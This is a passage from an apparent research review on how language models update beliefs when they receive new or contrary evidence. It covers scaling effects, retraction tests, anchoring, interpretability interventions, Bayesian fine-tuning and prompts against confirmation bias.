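The confident model always updates half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale, so its correlation is 1. The vague model does not update on half of the evidence, and its correlation is only 0.71. Both have a slope of 0.5. But the average squared error, measured in doublings of the odds, is 4 for the confident model and 0.5 for the vague one. A model that assigns more extreme likelihoods has larger updates to make, so its errors can be larger.

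A fairer comparison divides the squared error by the error the same model would make if it never updated. If the updates average about zero, the published figures are enough to calculate this.

relative error = 1 − 2 × slope + (slope / correlation)²

By this measure, the larger model did better in all five families (last column of the first table). In Llama 3, the relative error fell from 57% to 47%. The larger Llama would still have the larger absolute error if its expected updates were more than about 11% bigger than the smaller model's. Both versions of the project can therefore be right about their own measure if their data were similar. Relative error tells us more about whether models update proportionally than correlation, which ignores how far a model moves, or absolute error, which depends on how confident the model is.

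Imran and colleagues describe another negative result, from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), in which GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, although it did better on other consistency checks. The original explanation was the reversal curse. They doubt this because their own test also reverses the order of claim and evidence, and their coefficient still rose with size. They suspect that the earlier study's measure penalised confidence. That's plausible, but they didn't rescore the GPT models to check. The comparison also involves only two models, which differ in much more than size.

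### Overshooting in larger instruction-tuned models

In the coin task of Samanta and colleagues, small instruction-tuned models often updated too little and large ones too much, so the models didn't simply move closer to Bayes' rule as they grew. Average error can hide this difference because it ignores direction. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, estimates of 55% and 95% are both wrong by 20 points. With one flip per message, the average error over the three coins was 26 points for Qwen 2.5 3B and about 15 for Llama 3 8B. Llama's error ranged from 7 to 25 points depending on the coin.

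The film-rating task gives a fuller comparison. The table shows all seven models' errors in inferring the viewer's type and predicting the rating. Errors are on the same scale, from 0 (a perfect match with the Bayesian answer) to 100.

| Model | Error on viewer's type | Error on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
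| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |

In both families, the error on the rating rose at every step in size, while the error on the type mostly fell. Overconfidence may again be the cause. Suppose the right probabilities for one to five stars are 5, 10, 30, 40 and 15%. A model that has no information about the viewer and gives each rating 20% has an error of 30. A model that correctly picks four stars as the most likely rating, but gives it 100%, has an error of 60. The larger models may therefore infer more about the viewer and still score worse, because they put too much probability on one rating.

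A similar pattern appeared when the models judged how urgent a patient's symptoms were. The largest models recognised emergencies almost perfectly and were better than the smallest at recognising routine cases, but they often rated cases in between too close to one of the extremes. Small models tended to rate cases that called only for observation as too urgent, while large ones tended to call them routine.

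The largest models were less sensitive to the form of the interaction when judging how urgently patients needed care. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower when they talked with the patient than when they only read the symptoms. The two largest, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B, showed no clear difference. This advantage did not hold in the forum disputes, where talking with the user most clearly reduced overall accuracy in Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B.

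Large models don't always overshoot, either. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what cards its opponent held in a two-player poker game. They compared 1,084 answers with two standards, one based only on the cards and one that also included the opponent's actions. The answers were slightly closer to the first, so the model made too little use of the actions. It also neglected how common different hands are. Both weights in the two-weight formula may therefore have been too low, which is a different fault from the overshooting in the coin task.

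A large model may also be able to update differently from its default. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* gave models explicit rules for weighing evidence, and the larger models followed them more closely. For example, under a rule for motivated updating, they convicted less often when later evidence contradicted earlier evidence.

### Retractions

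Park and colleagues' retraction tests included three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In the selection task, a candidate loses priority and the model must choose again by score. The table shows accuracy when the answer should stay the same and when it should change, with and without a brief explanation first. The table also includes three models of similar size from other developers.

| Model | Stay, direct | Change, direct | Stay, explained | Change, explained |
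|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2% | 99% | 61% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 93% | 9% | 96% |

When the answer should stay the same, direct accuracy rose steadily with size in Gemma 3. In Qwen3, it fell as size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, then jumped to almost 100%. The differences between developers were even larger. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 91%, so a model's size would hardly help to predict its accuracy.

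A brief explanation almost removed the differences between the Qwen3 models. With the explanation, the 4B model scored nearly as high as the 32B model did without it. Gemma 3 4B seems to have improved just as much, but it also got worse at cases where the answer should change, so it was probably keeping its first answer more often.

The other three tasks show the same contrast between direct and explained answers. Averaged over the two kinds of case, direct accuracy didn't always rise with size. On ProofWriter, a logic task, Qwen3 scored 32%, 48% and 26% at 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When the models explained first, average accuracy rose with each increase in size in both families on all four tasks, except for a two-point drop between the two larger Qwen3 models on FOLIO. Larger models may better understand what a retraction implies but not reliably use that understanding when they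 answer immediately.

Fine-tuning also shows that small models have enough capacity for the selection task. After training on it, Qwen3 4B and 14B and Gemma 3 4B and 12B all gave the right answer in at least 99% of cases of each kind.

### Conflicting sources

Parameter count poorly predicts how much weight a model gives its earlier beliefs. Kawada and Kellis found that models of the same size could have different prior weights in the same subject. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of model and subject, so a model that kept its earlier beliefs in arithmetic might not do so in genetics.

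Within a model family, larger models may give more weight to their earlier beliefs. In arithmetic, when a tool proposed an answer, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B gave their earlier beliefs much more weight than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B did. But when a user proposed the answer, the two Gemma models gave their earlier beliefs almost the same weight, and Qwen3 32B gave its earlier beliefs less weight than Llama 3.1 8B did.

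Kawada and Kellis also found that the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose a tool is right 60% of the time, and two models always adopt its answer. A model that is right 30% of the time alone will improve to 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time will fall to 60%. If larger models are usually more accurate, a test that measures only the change in accuracy could make them seem worse at handling evidence even when they update in the same way as smaller models. To avoid this drop, the stronger model has to take its own accuracy into account.

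Carletti and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Neither the models' preference for numbers over text nor their use of dates changed steadily with size. When the text was right, some of the larger models were correct less than half the time, which means they consistently followed the wrong source rather than choosing at random. The 14B model was the least affected by changes to the subject or the answer options, so greater size made the answers more stable but did not improve the choice of source.

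### What else changes with size

Models in the same family can differ in the amount of training data and in fine-tuning, as well as in size. Fine-tuning could explain why the larger instruction-tuned models overshot while all the base models fell short. Samanta and colleagues point to OpenAI's report that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before fine-tuning and much less so afterwards. They also cite research that traces overconfidence to training that rewards confident answers regardless of quality. Separating the effects of size and fine-tuning would require running the same test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of every size in a family. The existing comparisons used different models and tests.

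Parameter count can be a misleading measure of model size, because mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token. When Sadhu and colleagues asked models to classify contrary updates, Gemma 4 26B, which has this design, did worse than both Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B. It has more total parameters than the 12B model but doesn't necessarily do more computation for each token.

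Reasoning often makes a larger difference than size. It nearly eliminated Qwen3 32B's bias on default rules in the same study, and Gemma 4 31B's errors in the protein task of *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Even a model with 397 billion parameters gave earlier flips too little weight in Li and colleagues' coin task.

The length of an interaction can also affect updating more than model size does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that the coefficient for Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs fell by more than half over ten rounds of a simple game. By comparison, going from 1.2 to 8 billion parameters raised the coefficient by only about an eighth in the base models. The comparison is rough because the two studies read the models' beliefs in different ways.

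### The leading models of 2026

Researchers can't place the leading commercial models on any of these curves, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish parameter counts. A newer or more expensive model may be larger, but it may also have had better data or more training in reasoning.

Li and colleagues ran their task on the open models and on three recent commercial ones, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Jhang's anchoring experiment, Xiao and Yu's search tests, and Feng and colleagues' study of medical diagnosis also included recent commercial models. Each of these tests covers one part of the problem, such as weighing old evidence against new or finding contrary evidence.

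The measurements that separate the prior weight from the evidence weight on ordinary questions come almost entirely from open models. Samanta and colleagues did not test closed models but recommend doing so, and Park and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters. Kawada and Kellis's method needs the exact probability of each possible answer before and after the evidence, and Imran and colleagues' method needs a base model and the probability of whole passages of text. The companies that make the leading models generally release neither. Outside researchers could instead ask these models to state their probabilities, or sample many answers, while varying the prior and the strength of the evidence separately. The retraction test is even easier to run because it needs only the model's answers.

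## Interventions inside the model and in its training

When a model gives the wrong answer after contrary evidence, a behavioural test usually can't show whether the model failed to detect a problem with its old conclusion or detected one but didn't use that information. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also change the model's training or prompt, but if that corrects the answers, they still need to find out whether the model now updates by the right amount in general or has only learned one task.

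### Following a suggested answer through the network

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a calculator reports 137 or 138. They then copy the activations for one token at one layer from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, those activations carry information that the answer depends on. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations to strengthen or weaken a feature.

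Both methods can show more than a probe, which shows that the activations contain some information but not that the model uses it.

Kawada and Kellis used interventions to trace how an answer suggested in the prompt becomes the model's own answer. Late in the network, at 79% of its depth in Llama and 81% in Qwen, the suggestion reaches the place where the model forms its answer. Raising the suggested answer accounted for nine times as much of the change as lowering the correct one. This result fits their law of evidence integration, in which evidence boosts only the proposed answer, but doesn't explain why the models also gave their earlier beliefs too little weight.

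The interventions also help explain why models adopted answers that they had rejected when asked to check them. In Llama, a direction in the activations indicated whether the suggested answer had failed the check, but steering along it had almost no effect on the final answer. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction changed the answer. So Llama seems to lack a connection between checking and answering, and making it better at checking might not help. Gemma's result fits the earlier finding that Gemma 4 31B adopted fewer wrong answers when it wrote out more of its working.

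The result for Llama is less conclusive than the one for Gemma. A probe may find a direction that is a by-product of the check, while the model uses another representation of the same information. Steering along that direction would then fail to change the answer even if the check influenced it.

Kawada and Kellis also found that when they changed a model's answer by intervening inside the model, its stated verdict on a suggestion could change to match. A verdict given after an answer may therefore partly reflect that answer. This supports the simpler explanation of why most models in DERELAB became much worse at recognising contrary updates when they had to judge the update before revising their answer.

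### Where anchoring arises

Two studies looked for the part of the network where an irrelevant number affects an estimate. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, using ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They ran the model on the normal prompt, then with the input disrupted, and then with the input disrupted but the activations from the first run put back for one token at one layer. The more this restored the original answer, the more those activations mattered.

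The anchor number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mostly at an early stage, when the model combines related tokens into larger units of meaning.

Owusu and colleagues studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured how much a number in the prompt reduced the correct option's lead over the option that matched the number. They then estimated how much each connection between model components contributed to this reduction. In Llama, the important connections mostly started in earlier layers, and their share dropped sharply after the middle layers. In Qwen, they started in the middle and later layers.

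The two accounts therefore agree on Llama, but Qwen's results contradict the general claim that anchoring is shallow. The agreement on Llama is also weak evidence, because Huang and colleagues used only ten questions, and the measure that Owusu and colleagues used correlated only weakly with how far high numbers moved the instruction-tuned Llama's estimates (0.18, compared with 0.60 for the instruction-tuned Qwen).

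An early effect is also consistent with the model forming its estimate late. Once the network has passed information about the anchor number to later tokens, restoring the activations at the number itself should make no further difference. The model could process the anchor in the early layers and use it much later, as it does with a suggested answer.

About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for high and low numbers, so a single correction might work in both directions. But it might stop working after further training. When tested in the base Qwen, the top 5% of connections found in that model recovered 92% of the effect of low numbers, but the top 5% found in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

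Neither study developed a targeted fix from its findings, but Huang and colleagues tested several general remedies. The table shows the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Background knowledge in the prompt | 51% | 40% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own unanchored answers | 33% | 37% |
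| Contrasting the predictions of an earlier and the final layer | 38 to 39% | 38 to 40% |

The improvements amount to no more than three questions out of about 100. Contrasting layers might have helped more if anchoring were simply an early-layer effect. The tests also included no numbers that were clearly good evidence, so even a remedy that worked might only have made the models ignore numbers.

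### Training on the guesses of a Bayesian model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples chosen to teach a particular skill. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach models to infer a user's preferences from the user's choices.

In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It is then told which flight the user chose. Each simulated user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference. These five possibilities for each of four features give 625 combinations, and the study uses 624 users. A Bayesian assistant starts by treating every user as equally likely, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice. After every round, the researchers ask for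 recommendations on 100 new sets of flights.

The Bayesian assistant recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People went from 39% to 47%. Most language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B was an exception, rising from 45% to 58%. Extending the task to 30 rounds, presenting the flights as plain numbers or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't meaningfully help.

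*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a later account of the work, explains that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. In the two-weight formula, such a model gives almost no weight to the evidence. A test with 500 real people supports this explanation. The untrained models did well after a single round, probably because most people do prefer cheap flights, but didn't improve afterwards.

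Models may have trouble turning their beliefs into choices, as well as updating them. When the researchers asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and then calculated the best flight from those ratings, the recommendations were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models in two ways. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. The other learned from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

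| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

A model learns better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. This is because the guesses depend only on evidence in the conversation. Suppose that 60% of the users who fit the evidence so far would choose flight A and 40% would choose flight B. The Bayesian assistant always recommends A. An assistant given the correct answers recommends B in 40% of these conversations, and nothing in them explains why.

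The Bayesian assistant's recommendations don't directly teach confidence, because it recommends A whether A's probability is 60% or 95%. With enough examples, the correct answers could in principle teach this difference better, because their frequencies would match the probabilities.

Training made the models respond more to the strength of the evidence. A choice between two flights that differ only in price is stronger evidence of the user's view of prices than a choice between flights that differ in everything. Gemma did not respond to this difference before training. Both trained versions did, and the one trained on Bayesian guesses responded much more strongly.

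### How far the flight training transferred

The researchers then tested the trained models on other tasks without further training. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with features such as distance and rating. The shopping task uses descriptions of real products, and users have goals such as buying a machine-washable shirt. The table shows accuracy in the final round.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
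|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on flights therefore taught the models something that carried over to shopping, though models trained directly on shopping did better. With real people, the trained models improved over the rounds, and those trained on Bayesian guesses did best in at least some model families. They also did better than the Bayesian assistant itself. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the assistant being less robust when people choose against their stated preferences.

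All these tasks require the model to infer fixed preferences from choices. Simulated users never choose against their preferences, so each choice rules out every set of preferences it doesn't fit. The training includes nothing like the banker's denial, which makes a sale less likely without ruling it out, and it includes no withdrawn choice or source whose reliability is stated. The results show that the skill carries over to new products, but don't show that it does so to other kinds of evidence.

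### The limit of Bayesian fine-tuning

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined what this training had changed inside Gemma 2 9B. It compared the two trained versions to find out whether a model recommended the wrong flight because it had the wrong belief about the user or because it used the right belief badly.

The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. In both versions, probes could decode a belief about the user's preferences from the activations, starting around layers 15 to 25 of 42. This belief was closer to the Bayesian assistant's in the version trained on Bayesian guesses.

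To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers implanted a different one. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations that supported a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights, and mixed this average into a new conversation. A model that uses its belief should then change its recommendation only where the new preference makes another flight better. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same. The other version scored 52%, close to chance. Mixing in a random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect.

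Changing the activations at one point had no effect, so the researchers had to change them over eight layers and more than 30 tokens. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. Llama's handling of failed checks also shows that information can be present at a point without having any influence there.

In a further test, which the paper's title refers to, the researchers used the exact formula to calculate the best flight from the belief they had read from the model. If the model used its belief badly, this should have greatly improved the recommendations.

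| Training | Model's own agreement with the Bayesian assistant | Agreement when a formula uses the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The version trained on Bayesian guesses fell 16 points short of 100% agreement, and the formula closed only 2 of those points. The other 14 seem to come from the belief itself, so further progress would have to come mainly from better beliefs. The version trained on correct answers lost 9 points by using its belief badly. Transferring beliefs between the two versions supports this account, since the better beliefs raised the weaker version's score on the implantation test from 52% to 61%, but not to 77%.

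The limit may come partly from measurement. If the probes read the model's beliefs imperfectly, those beliefs are better than they appear, and the model uses them less well than it appears to.

The training also helped with order effects, since shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version's accuracy. Individual recommendations could still have changed in both directions without affecting overall accuracy. The models remained overconfident by the study's standard. They put more probability on the flight they recommended than the Bayesian assistant did, although the assistant's figures depend on a scale that the researchers chose. We would expect this overconfidence from training on recommendations alone.

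### Rewarding the right set of hypotheses

Training can also directly reward a model for stating accurate beliefs. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on BeliefTrack, which asks a model to list every hypothesis the evidence still allows. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is the number of hypotheses in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the correct list consists of the ascending rule and the sum rule, a model that names only the ascending rule gets 1/2.

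They trained one version on hidden rules and another on circuit faults, then tested both on both tasks, using rules and faults that had not appeared in training. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B. Each cell gives the rates of failure to keep a correct list, to update after a correction, and to ignore an irrelevant remark. As before, one failure in three attempts counts as a failure.

| Version | Hidden rule | Circuit fault |
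|---|---|---|
| Original | 47%, 60%, 84% | 43%, 63%, 95% |
| Instructed to track the evidence | 49%, 69%, 81% | 47%, 64%, 81% |
| Trained on hidden rules | 6%, 8%, 19% | 20%, 21%, 35% |
| Trained on circuit faults | 31%, 34%, 42% | 12%, 16%, 16% |

The paper reports an average reduction in failures of 70.9% across this model and the older Qwen2.5 7B, combining the task each model was trained on with the one it was not. The average reduction was about 87% on the trained task and 55% on the other. Training on hidden rules transferred better, cutting failures on circuits by about 69%, while training on circuits cut failures on hidden rules by 42%.

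This training transferred much better than fine-tuning on one retraction task did, although the two BeliefTrack tasks are more alike. Both ask which hypotheses remain after a series of observations that are certain. The improvement in handling irrelevant remarks is more surprising, because the training included none. Scores on general tests of knowledge and school mathematics stayed about the same.

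The original models failed more often when a correction came long after the mistaken evidence. Training largely removed this problem on the trained task and reduced it on the other task.

Xu and colleagues also steered the original model towards the trained one. They collected cases that only the trained model got right, averaged the difference between the two models' activations just before the answer, and added this difference to the original model. On hidden rules, this reduced failures to update by 92% and failures to keep a correct list by 79%. On circuits, the reductions were only 24% and 21%. The original model therefore already had much of the ability needed for hidden rules, and a small change to its activations was enough to make it use that ability. The experiment doesn't show what the added difference represents.

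This training can't correct the size of an update, because a hypothesis is either on the list or off it. A model gets the same reward whether it considers a listed hypothesis 51% or 99% likely. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained to filter out irrelevant remarks might ignore legitimate feedback. An uncertain report from a user could count as irrelevant in BeliefTrack but deserve some weight elsewhere.

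*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to agents that often answer while their stated beliefs still leave several possibilities open. In one group of tasks, most of the early answers that remained after training came with overconfident beliefs, so here too the agents used their beliefs better, but the beliefs still contained errors.

### Prompts against confirmation bias

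Prompting takes less compute than training. In their game of finding a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, Jhaveri and colleagues tested two prompts that psychologists had developed to reduce confirmation bias in people.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to take a property of its last example and propose an example with the opposite property. After 2, 4, 6, for instance, it might try a set of decreasing numbers. The Dual-Goal prompt tells the model to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. The table shows how often models found the rule in 80 games.

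| Model | Standard prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal prompts both helped every model that reasoned before answering, and the overall gains were statistically significant. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites gave small gains on average, while Dual-Goal often made results worse. Success also depended on more than looking for contrary evidence. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model then proposed fewer examples that contradicted its guess.

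The researchers next fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on their own games played with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The models then did about as well without the prompt as with it. They also improved on the Blicket test, a puzzle in which the player puts objects on a machine to discover which ones turn it on. But they improved less than when given a version of the prompt written for that puzzle, so part of the benefit was specific to the number game.

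The transfer test furthest from the training task used competition mathematics. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it so and let it try again up to five times. The fine-tuned Qwen3 8B solved 60% of AIME 2025 problems and 40% of a harder set, compared with 33% and 30% for the original model. The 32B model's gains, from 73 to 80% and from 52 to 54%, were not statistically significant.

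These gains suggest that the training made the smaller model more likely to abandon a failed approach, which is useful but isn't the same as updating proportionally. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a model that only varied its answers more would also have scored higher. The model was also told an answer was wrong only when it was, so a model that gave up its answers too easily would have done just as well. That model would do worse when a user objects to a correct answer.
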